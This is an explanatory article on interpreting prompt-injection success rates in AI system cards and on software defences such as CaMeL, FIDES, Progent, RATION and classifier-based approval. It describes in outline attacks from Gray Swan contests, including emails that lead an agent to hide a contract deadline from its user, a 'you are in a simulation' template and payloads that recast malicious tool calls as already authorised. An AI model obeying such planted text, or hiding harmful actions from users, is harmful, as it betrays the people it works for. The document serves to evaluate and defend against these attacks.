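AI companies usually report prompt-injection results in a system card, a document that comes out with a new model and describes how the company tested it. Suppose a card gives an attack success rate of 1%. The model might resist nearly everyone, or it might give way in most tasks to anyone who keeps trying for an afternoon. A reader can find out which by asking:

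1. What counts as one attack? The rate could be a share of attempts, conversations or scenarios, and a success may require more than the harmful action.
2. How many attempts did the attacker have at each scenario?
3. Did the attacker adapt to this model, or did the testers replay payloads that somebody had written for another one?
4. Which safeguards were on?
5. Does the figure describe the model or the product? A customer's agent also has a harness, permissions and sometimes a second model that takes over part of the work.

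Several of the published scores use attacks from public contests run by the security company Gray Swan. Those contests show how much the answers change a rate.

### Gray Swan's 2025 contest

In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people spent four weeks trying to make AI agents break their own rules, for $171,800 in prizes. They made about 1.8 million attempts on agents running on 22 models, and more than 62,000 succeeded, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). The sponsors included the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

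By those totals, 3.4% of attempts succeeded. The researchers report an average of 12.7% because they divided the successes by user sessions, and a session could presumably contain several attempts. By type of violation, the rate was 100%, because participants got every model to commit every type at least once. All three figures are correct, and a company could use any of them in a headline.

The total also mixes direct attacks, such as posing as a 14-year-old and asking a shopping agent to buy a gun, with indirect ones, such as planting text in a log entry. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and indirect ones in 27.1%. The two groups covered slightly different violations, but the gap was wider for forbidden actions alone, at 4.2% for direct attacks and 36.8% for indirect ones. Only the indirect figures are much use for judging the risk from the clerk's invoices.

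The number of attempts also made a large difference. After the contest, the researchers ran 4,700 selected successful attacks on 19 models. The models failed on 20% to 60% of the violations with one attack per violation, and most came close to 100% with ten. These attacks had already worked, so an average participant would have needed more tries, and the models are long out of date. But a one-attempt rate in a newer card is still likely to rise with repeated attempts.

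Even models in the same contest can be hard to compare. OpenAI's o3 entered late, and the researchers warn that this may have inflated its attack success rate, presumably because participants had already practised for weeks.

### The indirect-injection arena

Gray Swan's later contest, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, is closer to the risks of an AI coworker. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Gray Swan has since held further rounds, up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection. Reflection is also co-sponsoring a new bug bounty in which people attack agents in the harnesses that companies use, which should be closer to a test of products.

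In one of the arena's scenarios, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. The participant writes the text of one marketing message in the inbox, aiming to get the assistant to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The participant can see the whole conversation and knows exactly which action the assistant has to take. The assistant then has a single turn, in which it can use its tools several times.

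Most scenarios have two checks. A program checks whether the agent took the harmful action, and a language model judges whether the agent's reply to the user hides what happened. An attack counts as successful only if the agent does both, so the success rate is lower than the rate of harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in about half of those, which gives its published rate of 8.5%. For a company worried about its bank statements, the 16% matters more, because telling the user afterwards doesn't undo the harm.

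Participants could also try an attack, look at the response and submit it for judging only if it seemed to have worked. Attacks succeeded in 3.2% of all attempts and in 12.8% of the 67,634 attempts submitted. Dziemian and colleagues count all attempts in their rates by model, which range from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini. The rate was 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Haiku 4.5.

Only 0.5% of participants' about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 succeeded, but those successes broke 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, or 35%. Successes against every model kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants weren't running out of attacks that worked.

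The averages also combine three kinds of agent. Agents that call tools did worst overall, at 4.8%, followed by agents that operate a screen (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%). But Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both did worst when operating a screen, at 1.1% and 16.2%. A firm whose agents click through web pages should therefore look for a separate figure for browser use. One of Anthropic's cards has separate sections for coding, computer use and browser use.

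Some of the study's co-authors work for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, whose models were in the contest. Participants saw the models only under random names, which should have limited any favouritism. However, ten models ran with extended reasoning switched off and three, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, ran with it on, so the comparison was not entirely even.

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is in a single turn, because a real attacker rarely sees the victim's conversation. The bound holds only for attackers no better than the participants, and for harm that has to stay hidden. They also warn against reading the rates as measures of security in real use.

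### Attacks carried over from other models

A transfer attack is a payload developed against one model and then used on another. To measure how well the arena's attacks transferred, Dziemian and colleagues took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all, and reran them on the 13 models and two others. The table gives four of the results.

| Model | Contest attempts that succeeded | Replayed attacks that succeeded |
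|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.8% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 45% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Not in the contest | 16% |

The replayed rates are higher because every attack in the set had already worked on at least one model. They also depend heavily on which model the attacks had worked on. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Sonnet 4.5.

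So the attack success rate depends heavily on which attacks are in the set, and this set consists mostly of attacks on weak models, because those were the easiest to collect. Opus 4.5's 2.5% is about 67 successful attacks. Attacks that had broken Claude and GPT models worked again on the same model at least half the time, so at least 22 of the 67 were probably attacks that people had written for Opus 4.5 itself. The set contains no such attacks for a model released after the contest, which lowers that model's attack success rate without making it any safer.

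A transfer test is still useful because it measures the risk from attackers who copy existing attacks. One template that tells the model it is inside a simulation worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes of wording.

### How a model can score under 1% and still be vulnerable

Kurakin and colleagues, citing Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), report that recent Gemini models and some Claude models score below 1% on attacks carried over from the arena. Those scores can be right even though the same team's swarm of attacking agents broke 34 of its 100 scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon.

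The two figures differ partly because the rate for transferred attacks is a share of attacks, while the 34% is a share of scenarios. The swarm's success rate per attempt was probably well under 1% too, so the published figures would be far apart even if the attacks had been equally effective.

They weren't equally good, though. The swarm could revise its attacks after every response, while the replayed attacks were fixed. The arena's goals are also clearly bad for the user, so a model can do well there partly by recognising harm. That didn't help Argon against the swarm, whose requests were harmless.

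Developers may also have learned from the old attacks. Gray Swan gives each company in the contest the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, so that it can improve its defences. This is a sensible use of the data, but training a model on such attacks could improve its score on them more than its resistance to new ones. It is unclear how much of Gemini's improvement comes from this.

Even when a card describes its attacker as adaptive, the attacker may be weak, because adaptive attackers vary a lot. On the same 80 AgentDojo scenarios, Kurakin and colleagues' own attacker succeeded six times and an attack from Prompt Siren, an open-source testing tool, succeeded only twice. A buyer can ask the vendor how often the attacker succeeded against another model. If it fails against every model, its failure against the vendor's model is little evidence that the model is robust.

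### Figures from the companies

The table lists some of the figures from company documents. The first row comes from Kurakin and colleagues. The coding figures are from the system card for Claude Fable 5, as quoted by the marketing agency Digital Applied (2026). VentureBeat reports the figures for Claude's browser agent and GPT-5.5, and the last row comes from xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026).

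| Model | Published figure | What the test covered | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent Gemini models | Success under 1% | Gray Swan's arena scenarios | Replayed attacks |
| Claude Fable 5 | Success 0.41% | Coding | Adaptive, 200 attempts per scenario |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Success 2.09% | Coding | As for Fable 5 |
| Claude as a browser agent | Success 31.5% per attempt | 129 browser environments, before safeguards | Adaptive |
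| GPT-5.5 | Robustness 0.963 | One surface | Known attacks |
| Grok 4.20 | Success 0.33 | AgentDojo | Benchmark attacks |

Only the Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 rows can be compared with each other. The GPT-5.5 test used known attacks, while the Claude test used an attacker that changed its approach during the test, so the other rows don't show that OpenAI's model is far safer in a browser than Anthropic's. VentureBeat makes the same point about these two numbers. Anthropic's looks worse largely because Anthropic chose a harder test, and buyers who penalise a company for doing so encourage other companies to publish results from easy tests.

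None of the rows covers Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra. A company considering buying an agent that runs on either should ask for that model's own results, since newer models don't always do better. GPT-5.5, for example, had a robustness score of 0.963, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4. If these scores are simply the share of attacks that failed, the share that succeeded rose about 18-fold, from 0.2% to 3.7%.

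Companies also write their rates in different formats, which can mislead readers. Grok's 0.33 is evidently a fraction, meaning 33%, while Fable 5's 0.41% is already a percentage. In another test, xAI lists a violation rate of 0.30 for Grok and writes that the model refuses most requests, which fits 30% better than 0.30%.

Fable 5's 0.41% shows why the unit and the number of attempts have to go together. If it is a share of scenarios, the attacker almost never won, even with 200 attempts. If it is a share of attempts, the attacker succeeded 0.82 times per scenario on average. Those successes might all have been in a handful of weak scenarios. If every attempt had the same independent chance, though, the attacker would have broken

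1 − (1 − 0.0041)²⁰⁰ ≈ 56%

of the scenarios. The improvement over Opus 4.8 is about fivefold either way, but a buyer would feel very differently about the two versions.

Some documents give only comparisons. VentureBeat found in a separate review that Google's card for Gemini 3 described "increased resistance to prompt injections" and improvements over earlier models, but gave no absolute success rates by surface. A halved failure rate could mean a drop from 2% to 1% or from 80% to 40%. A record result is also only a comparison, and it may not extend to other tests. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's injection benchmark, while on coding and computer-use safety tests it scored between two of the company's earlier models.

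### The model and the product

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains. Fable is for general use, with stricter limits on biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is for vetted organisations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for their successors.

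A version with more safeguards can be easier to hijack if those safeguards hand tasks to a less resistant model. When Fable's classifiers object to a request, a different model can take over the task. The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that every successful attack in Anthropic's own attack tests of Fable 5.1 ran on this fallback model. If so, a test of the main model alone would have missed all of them. Anthropic also says that the classifiers block some harmless requests, so a user could get the fallback model during ordinary work. A customer should ask which model takes over, and whether the published rate includes the runs in which it did.

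Published figures can also overstate the risk to customers. Google's swarm tests left out the defences that surround Gemini in its products, and the 31.5% for Claude's browser agent applies before safeguards. Customers who have the safeguards switched on should do better than these figures. A careful vendor would publish results with and without safeguards, because the results without them show what happens when an attacker gets past them.

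Neither number reflects the tools and permissions the customer adds. If the clerk's agent can email anyone and read the whole shared drive, a vendor's test with a few simulated tools won't show how much harm one failure could do.

### Turning a rate into a number of compromises

If attacks succeed 1% of the time and an agent carries out 1,000 attacked tasks, about ten will end in a compromise (1,000 × 0.01). This is a useful check on percentages that sound negligible. It assumes that:

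- each of the 1,000 tasks contains one attack, and the 1% is a rate per attack
- the agent reads the payload as reliably as it did in the test
- the attackers, tasks, model and safeguards resemble those in the test.

Ten is also only an average. If the attacks are independent, the number that succeed will usually be between about 4 and 17. But if one attacker sends the same payload a thousand times, it might be zero or several hundred, depending on whether that payload works on that agent.

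Most tasks in an office contain no attack. If the test put the payload where the agent always read it, a fuller sum is

expected compromises = tasks × share attacked × exposure rate × success rate

Suppose a company's agents carry out 100,000 tasks a month, one task in 1,000 contains an attack, and the agent reads the payload in half of those. If 1% of the attacks it reads succeed, the company should expect one compromise every two months. Dziemian and colleagues rightly warn that even low success rates matter when agents process thousands of outside documents a day, but the number of compromises depends on how many of those documents are hostile. The share of tasks that contain an attack is the hardest of the four numbers to estimate, and it could jump as soon as someone decides to target the company.

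Multiplying a per-scenario rate, such as the swarm's 34%, by the number of hostile emails would greatly exaggerate the danger from each email.

The opposite mistake is to use an average rate per attempt for an attacker who has tested payloads in private and sends only one that worked. The better figure for such an attacker is how often a proven payload works again. In the arena, this was at least half the time, even on Claude and GPT models. If a supplier sent the clerk ten invoices containing a payload that works half the time, and the agent read them all, the company should expect about five compromises.

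## Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

A company can limit the damage from injections that succeed, because ordinary software can refuse a harmful request even when an injection has tricked the agent into making it. Researchers' designs differ mainly in whether that software checks where a piece of data came from, which tool the agent is trying to use, or how much the agent has already done. Most designs also leave some decisions to people, who are rather bad at making them.

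### CaMeL on one task

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed in 2025, splits the work between two models. As Ma and colleagues describe it, a privileged model writes a program from the user's request alone, and a quarantined model reads untrusted data but can't call tools. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the program. Suppose the accounts clerk asks the agent to mail the finance manager a list of this month's supplier invoices, with amounts and due dates.

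1. The privileged model reads the clerk's request and writes a short program. It searches the mailbox for invoices, extracts the supplier, amount and due date from each, builds a list, looks up the finance manager's address and sends the list there. This model never sees an invoice.
2. The interpreter runs the search and stores the eleven invoices, labelling each with where it came from and who may read it.
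3. The quarantined model reads each invoice and returns the three values. A hidden request to email bank statements may well fool this model, but it has no tool for sending anything.
4. The labels follow the data. An amount taken from a supplier's invoice keeps that supplier's label, and so does the list that contains it.
5. Before the list goes out, the interpreter checks the call against a policy for the mail tool. The address came from the company's directory and the finance manager may read the contents, so the interpreter sends the mail. If the address had come from an invoice, the interpreter would block the call or ask the clerk.

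### What CaMeL guarantees and what it leaves open

The hidden request can't add a step to the program, because the program was finished before any model read the request. An invoice can't supply the address for an email either, if the policy forbids it. Unlike the protection from a trained model or detector, both of these hold even if the payload fools the quarantined model completely, so the attacker gains nothing on these two points by rewording it.

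False content can still get through. An invoice can state the wrong amount, or hidden text in it can make the quarantined model report the wrong amount, and the intended recipient then gets a false figure. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example in which an email makes the model write an empty summary. A stricter policy could require the contents of a message to come from trusted sources too, but then the agent could never send anyone a summary of outside mail.

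The guarantee also depends on correct labels. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that labelling schemes treat the user's own request as trusted, so any hostile text the user pastes in is wrongly labelled as trusted. Such a scheme would have failed for this reason in Anthropic's internal exercise, in which a colleague pasted a ready-made prompt into Claude Code.

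Information can also leak indirectly. If a program takes a visible step only when a private figure is above a threshold, anyone who sees the step learns that the figure is above that threshold, even though the program never disclosed the figure itself. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two indirect leaks against their own system, one of which used errors the attacker triggered deliberately.

### The cost in completed tasks

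CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Other teams have found much larger drops in task completion. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, AgentDyn and DTap, a benchmark that simulates more than 50 services in 14 fields of work.

| Test | Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL |
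|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, CaMeL's developers | o3 | 84% | 77% |
| AgentDojo, Du and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 86.0% | 42.5% |
| AgentDojo, Ma and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% |
| AgentDojo, Ma and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | 66.7% | 26.3% |
| DTap, Du and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 80.7% | 68.7% |
| AgentDyn, Du and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 68.3% | 0.0% |

The choice of model probably explains much of the spread. The privileged model has to write a correct program without seeing the data, and o3 was a strong reasoning model for its time. Current models should do better at this than GPT-4o mini did.

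A better model won't fully solve the problem on AgentDyn, though, because the tasks depend on instructions that the agent finds along the way, which a program written beforehand can't contain. The zero also partly reflects missing preparation. CaMeL needs extensive policies written for each set of tools, which is why Ma and colleagues left it out of their own AgentDyn tests. It is also more expensive to run, using about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an ordinary agent.

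### FIDES and labels on information flow

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft wanted to keep this kind of guarantee without fixing the whole plan in advance. In their system, FIDES, the planning model chooses one step at a time, as in an ordinary agent, and the software keeps a label on everything in the model's context.

The label has two parts. Integrity records whether the data is trusted or untrusted, and confidentiality records who may read it. (*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes a simpler version of confidentiality with only two values, public and secret.) When the software combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece is, and

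readers of the result = readers of the first ∩ readers of the second

For example, if only client A and the firm may read one valuation, and only client B and the firm may read another, then only the firm may read a summary of both.

If the planner read a single untrusted email, its whole context would become untrusted, and the policy would then block most actions that matter. FIDES avoids this by storing the email in a variable and giving the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to a tool without reading the email, or have a quarantined model with no tools extract information from it.

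Suppose the user asks the agent to check an email for a meeting request and add any it finds to the calendar. The planner's next step now depends on the email's contents. The planner can restrict the quarantined model to answering yes or no, so an attacker can influence the plan by only one bit. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and time into another variable, which the planner passes to the calendar without reading it. An attacker can still make the agent book an unwanted meeting, but can't make it transfer money instead.

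On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, fixed attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and 21 times against FIDES with its policy checks switched off. With the checks on, Costa and colleagues found no genuine successes. An ordinary agent with the same checks was just as safe, but it completed 37.5% of the banking tasks, down from 98.8% without them, while FIDES with the checks completed 52.5%. The checks therefore provide the security, and hiding the data mainly helps the agent complete more tasks under them.

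Many of the lost banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. FIDES blocked these by design, because it is no better than the model at distinguishing honest instructions in an untrusted file from hostile ones.

### Progent and rules on tool use

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025; not the Shi who led Google's work on Gemini) checks the name and inputs of each tool call against a list of rules and blocks any call that no rule allows. A rule might allow Slack messages to Alice and nobody else. Progent does not track the flow of data. It is also much easier to add to an existing product, since it can sit between the agent and its tools without any change to the agent.

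A language model writes the rules for each task. In Shi and colleagues' example, the user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The initial rules allow only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent mail on Slack, so the model proposes rules that allow reading mail and posting on Slack. When the agent learns the user's Slack name, the model narrows the Slack rule to allow messages only to that user. One of the recent emails contains a request to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so the software blocks the call.

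With GPT-4o as the agent's model, Progent cut the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent still completed about as many tasks as before.

### When a model writes the policy

The model that updates Progent's rules reads the same tool results as the agent, so an attacker can try to use those results to make a new permission seem necessary for the task. If the model adds the permission, the software will enforce a policy that the attacker influenced.

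Progent's answer is to compare the old and new rules with a solver, a program that can prove whether one set of rules allows anything the other doesn't. New rules that only remove permissions take effect at once, while rules that add permissions need approval. On AgentDojo only 6% of updates needed it. Shi and colleagues tried several ways of handling those:

- Refusing every expansion gave the best security of the automatic settings. An attacker then can't gain permissions during the run, but the agent can't carry out a to-do list it hasn't yet read.
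- Approving every expansion let slightly more attacks through. The 1.0% comes from this setting, which Shi and colleagues used to represent a careless user.
- Having a person review the initial rules and every expansion cut the success rate to 0%. The reviewer in this test was somebody with strong security awareness, who would always reject a malicious address.

So the 0% is what an ideal reviewer could achieve. Approval also can't make up for a vague request. If the clerk asks the agent to "deal with whatever the suppliers are asking for", nobody can say which new permissions go too far.

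People can write the rules instead, as they do for CaMeL. An invoice can't influence a policy that an engineer wrote before the agent read the invoice. But someone has to write rules for every tool and keep them up to date, which is presumably why Progent's developers automated the work.

### Results under adaptive attack

Ma and colleagues used AutoDojo, their low-budget adaptive attacker, to test four defences of this type: CaMeL, Progent, DRIFT and ROPE. DRIFT has a language model plan the agent's steps and judge departures from the plan. ROPE, which several of the same researchers developed, blocks a call if a sensitive input, such as an account number, came from untrusted content. The table gives AutoDojo's success rate and the share of tasks the agent completed when nobody attacked it.

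| Defence | GPT-4o mini, attacks succeeding | GPT-4o mini, tasks completed | GPT-5.4 mini, attacks succeeding | GPT-5.4 mini, tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 66.7% | 8.7% | 77.2% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 26.3% | 1.8% | 52.6% |
| ROPE | 4.4% | 59.6% | 1.8% | 66.7% |
| DRIFT | 6.4% | 49.1% | 1.0% | 50.9% |
| Progent | 7.7% | 63.2% | 1.5% | 73.7% |

These defences did far better than detectors such as PIGuard (28.0% on GPT-4o mini). No banking attack got past CaMeL or ROPE on any model for which Ma and colleagues report results. A rule that checks where an account number came from gives the same result however normal the bill looks.

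Adapting to the defence also helped attackers much less here. It roughly doubled the attack success rate against DRIFT, where a language model judges suspicious instructions at run time, and barely changed it against CaMeL.

The low rates for Progent and DRIFT probably make them look somewhat safer than they are. To save money, Ma and colleagues developed the attacks with a cheaper model writing or checking the policy, then measured them with GPT-4o in that role. They say an attacker who practised on the real set-up would do better. AutoDojo also had only six rounds, and Nasr and colleagues did not try their stronger attacks on designs like these.

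Progent's usefulness also depends on the tasks the agent is given. On AgentDyn, Progent reduced the share of tasks that GPT-4o mini completed from 46.7% to 6.7%, whereas ROPE reduced it to 43.3%.

### The June 2026 re-test of Progent

Shi and colleagues had tested Progent against adaptive attacks themselves. Their payloads told the policy-writing model to allow the attacker's tools, and they approved every expansion of the policy automatically. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for the security company LaunchSafe, read the results as showing that roughly 0.5% to 4.2% of attacks succeeded. They repeated the test in June 2026 with a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, as both the agent and the policy writer. Their payload described the malicious action as a routine step that somebody had already authorised.

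| Set of tasks | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The re-test weakly supports the original result. The workspace attacks failed even without a defence, so they don't test Progent and only lower the averages. Without them, the averages are about 39%, 6% and 4%. The adaptive attack was also a single template that nobody refined in response to failures. It did worse than the standard attack overall, probably because its softer wording, meant to look harmless to the policy writer, was also less effective at steering the agent. Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge that the low figure may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence.

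In their test, Progent had greater drawbacks than Shi and colleagues had found. Under attack, the agent completed 27.1% of its tasks with Progent and 45.2% without it, and each task took about 15 times as many calls to a language model with Progent.

Limits on what the agent can do remain untested against an attacker who uses only permitted actions. A rule that lets the agent email the finance manager also lets it send that manager a false account number.

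### RATION and limits that add up over a task

An agent can do harm through a series of calls that are each permitted. Du and colleagues, at Perplexity and two universities, give the example of a planted log entry that gets an agent to restart a service over and over. The agent has permission for each restart, but the service never comes back up. Their system, RATION, published in October 2026, therefore checks each call and also keeps running totals.

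Before the task starts, a language model turns the restrictions in the user's request, such as a named recipient or a maximum payment, into rules and sorts the request into a category. For each category, RATION has a list of permitted tools and three limits drawn from earlier harmless runs: total tool calls, calls that change something or contact an outsider, and tokens used. Each limit is normally the 95th percentile of those runs, so about one in 20 harmless tasks should exceed it.

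Ordinary software then checks each call and blocks any that breaks a rule from the request or uses a tool that isn't on the list. If a call would take the agent over one of the running limits, the software holds the call and prompts the agent to reconsider, then raises the limit by half, so an agent that persists can continue.

| Benchmark | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, RATION | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, RATION |
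|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% | 16.5% | 80.7% | 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% | 1.4% | 68.3% | 63.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% | 0.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |

The 63.3% task completion on AgentDyn is the most impressive figure, because CaMeL completed no tasks there and Progent completed 6.7%. But the running limits added little of the security. When Du and colleagues added the controls one at a time on AgentDyn, the rules taken from the user's request cut attack success from 53.7% to 9.1%. Adding the list of tools lowered it to 5.9%, and adding the running limits lowered it to 1.4%. In DTap's telecom tasks, the running limits did not change attack success, which makes sense because a single email is enough to steal a valuation.

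RATION's policy writer reads only the user's request, so text in an invoice can't influence it as it could Progent's. But when Du and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on the telecom tasks, the two automated ones succeeded in 12.0% and 15.7% of cases, mostly through altered tool descriptions. When the software restored the original descriptions before each run, both rates fell to 1.2%. Altered descriptions may also explain part of CaMeL's poor result on DTap, where attacks still succeeded 28.4% of the time, because CaMeL's planner has to trust the tool descriptions too. A company that uses connectors run by outsiders should have the harness keep an approved copy of each description and reject changes.

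The other defences in the adaptive test faced only payloads tuned to RATION, so the test doesn't show how they would do against attackers who adapted to them. RATION also learned its limits from harmless runs of the same benchmark, on tasks much like the test tasks. A firm whose work varies more would get looser limits or more interruptions.

### Whether people read approval prompts

CaMeL, Progent and most commercial AI coworkers ask the user when the software can't decide. The best evidence on how well this works comes from Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts were presumably for safe commands, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless.

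Stronger evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the research firm replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were working in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may be more careful at their real jobs. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was announcing an automatic alternative to approval prompts. Still, the effect is so large that a company shouldn't count on these prompts to stop an attack, particularly late in a long task.

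Many users also switch the prompts off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections are surely about taste rather than safety, but they suggest that people read the plans. Users may pay more attention to one decision about a whole task, described in language they understand, than to fifty decisions about single commands.

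### What a prompt must show

The clerk can't judge a payment from a prompt that shows only "Allow the payment tool?" To catch the bill with the changed account, the clerk would need to see something like "Pay £4,200 to an account that appears only in today's invoice. Your last six payments to this supplier went to a different account."

That prompt shows the action's effect, the amount, the recipient and the source of the decisive detail. For a message, it should also show the text and attachments that will be sent. It has to identify the recipient by account holder, because the address alone would have looked harmless in PromptArmor's attack on Cowork. A harness can show where a detail came from only if it has tracked its source, as CaMeL and FIDES do, so source labels are useful even in a product that leaves the final decision to the user. None of these studies tested such prompts on office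 workers, so how much the prompts would help is a guess.

### Approval by classifier

Anthropic's auto mode replaces manual approval with a classifier that approves or blocks each action. It became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. In October, the company announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on those plans within a week, so a buyer who expects manual approval should check the setting.

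Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's own explanations. Neither the text of a hostile invoice nor the explanations of an agent hijacked by it can therefore influence the classifier directly. The drawback is that the classifier can't see where a detail came from. If the agent pays an account the user never mentioned, the classifier can't check whether the account number was on the right bill.

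Anthropic has published error rates from several tests:

| What the classifier judged | Number of cases | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% of harmless calls |
| Dangerous actions from real sessions | 52 | Missed 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Missed 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands from the experiment with testers | 1,053 | Missed 11% |
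| Attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, after improvements | Not given | Missed 7% |

The 17% miss rate is about nine misses in 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user said as permission. A user who asks the agent to clean up a piece of work hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the work's history.

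In the experiment, the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. The experiment doesn't contradict this, because it measured routine clicking rather than careful review.

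None of these tests measures how often a prompt injection gets past the classifier. A test that Anthropic commissioned comes closer. The testing company Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack agents, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded when those models ran without auto mode, so the classifier had almost no successful attacks to stop. The payloads were also developed against an older Claude model. In the same test, OpenAI's equivalent cut attack success on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%.

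Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a less favourable result from outside the company. In a stress test on 128 ambiguous cases from the running of computer systems, auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. Many of these were file edits, which auto mode allows within a project without consulting the classifier. The cases were chosen to be hard, so 81% isn't a rate to expect in ordinary use, but an office should find out which actions the classifier doesn't check.

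### Removing one ability at a time

An agent at a small firm that values businesses might read suppliers' mail, have access to the folder of client valuations and be able to send messages. Together these abilities make up the lethal trifecta, and a supplier's email could get the agent to send out a valuation. The firm could remove any one of the three abilities.

| Ability removed | Harm that disappears | Harm that remains | Task lost |
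|---|---|---|---|
| Reading suppliers' mail | Suppliers can no longer hijack the agent by email | Payloads in web pages, shared files or pasted text | Sorting and answering suppliers' mail |
| Opening client valuations | The agent can't leak or alter a valuation | Theft of other mail, and false messages in the firm's name | Preparing client reports and answering questions about them |
| Sending messages | Valuations can't leave by message, and nobody receives a false one | Altered valuations, false summaries, and leaks through web requests or shared folders | Replying without a person's help |

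Each of these limits prevents a serious harm but also removes much of the reason for having the agent. Narrower limits preserve more of its usefulness. For example, the agent could write drafts for an employee to send. It would still do most of the work, and the employee would see the recipient and text in a familiar form before sending. By the fiftieth draft, though, the employee may be reading no more carefully than Anthropic's testers read their prompts.

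The firm could instead let the agent write only to addresses on its client list. This would stop the agent from sending a valuation directly to the supplier, but not from sending client B's valuation to client A. To prevent that, the software has to check that the recipient is one of the valuation's permitted readers, as FIDES does.

This firm would probably do better to split the agent in two. One agent reads and answers suppliers' mail, with no access to valuations. The other opens valuations and writes to clients, but never reads suppliers' mail. A supplier who hijacks the mail agent can then make it send foolish replies, but can't reach a valuation. The two agents must not share a memory or a working folder, or a payload could cross between them.

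The split rules out any task that needs both, such as updating a valuation when a surveyor emails a revised figure. Instead, an employee can copy the figure across, or software can pass on only a single number. A number can't contain instructions, but it can still be wrong, so somebody should check it with the surveyor before it changes the valuation of a client's business.
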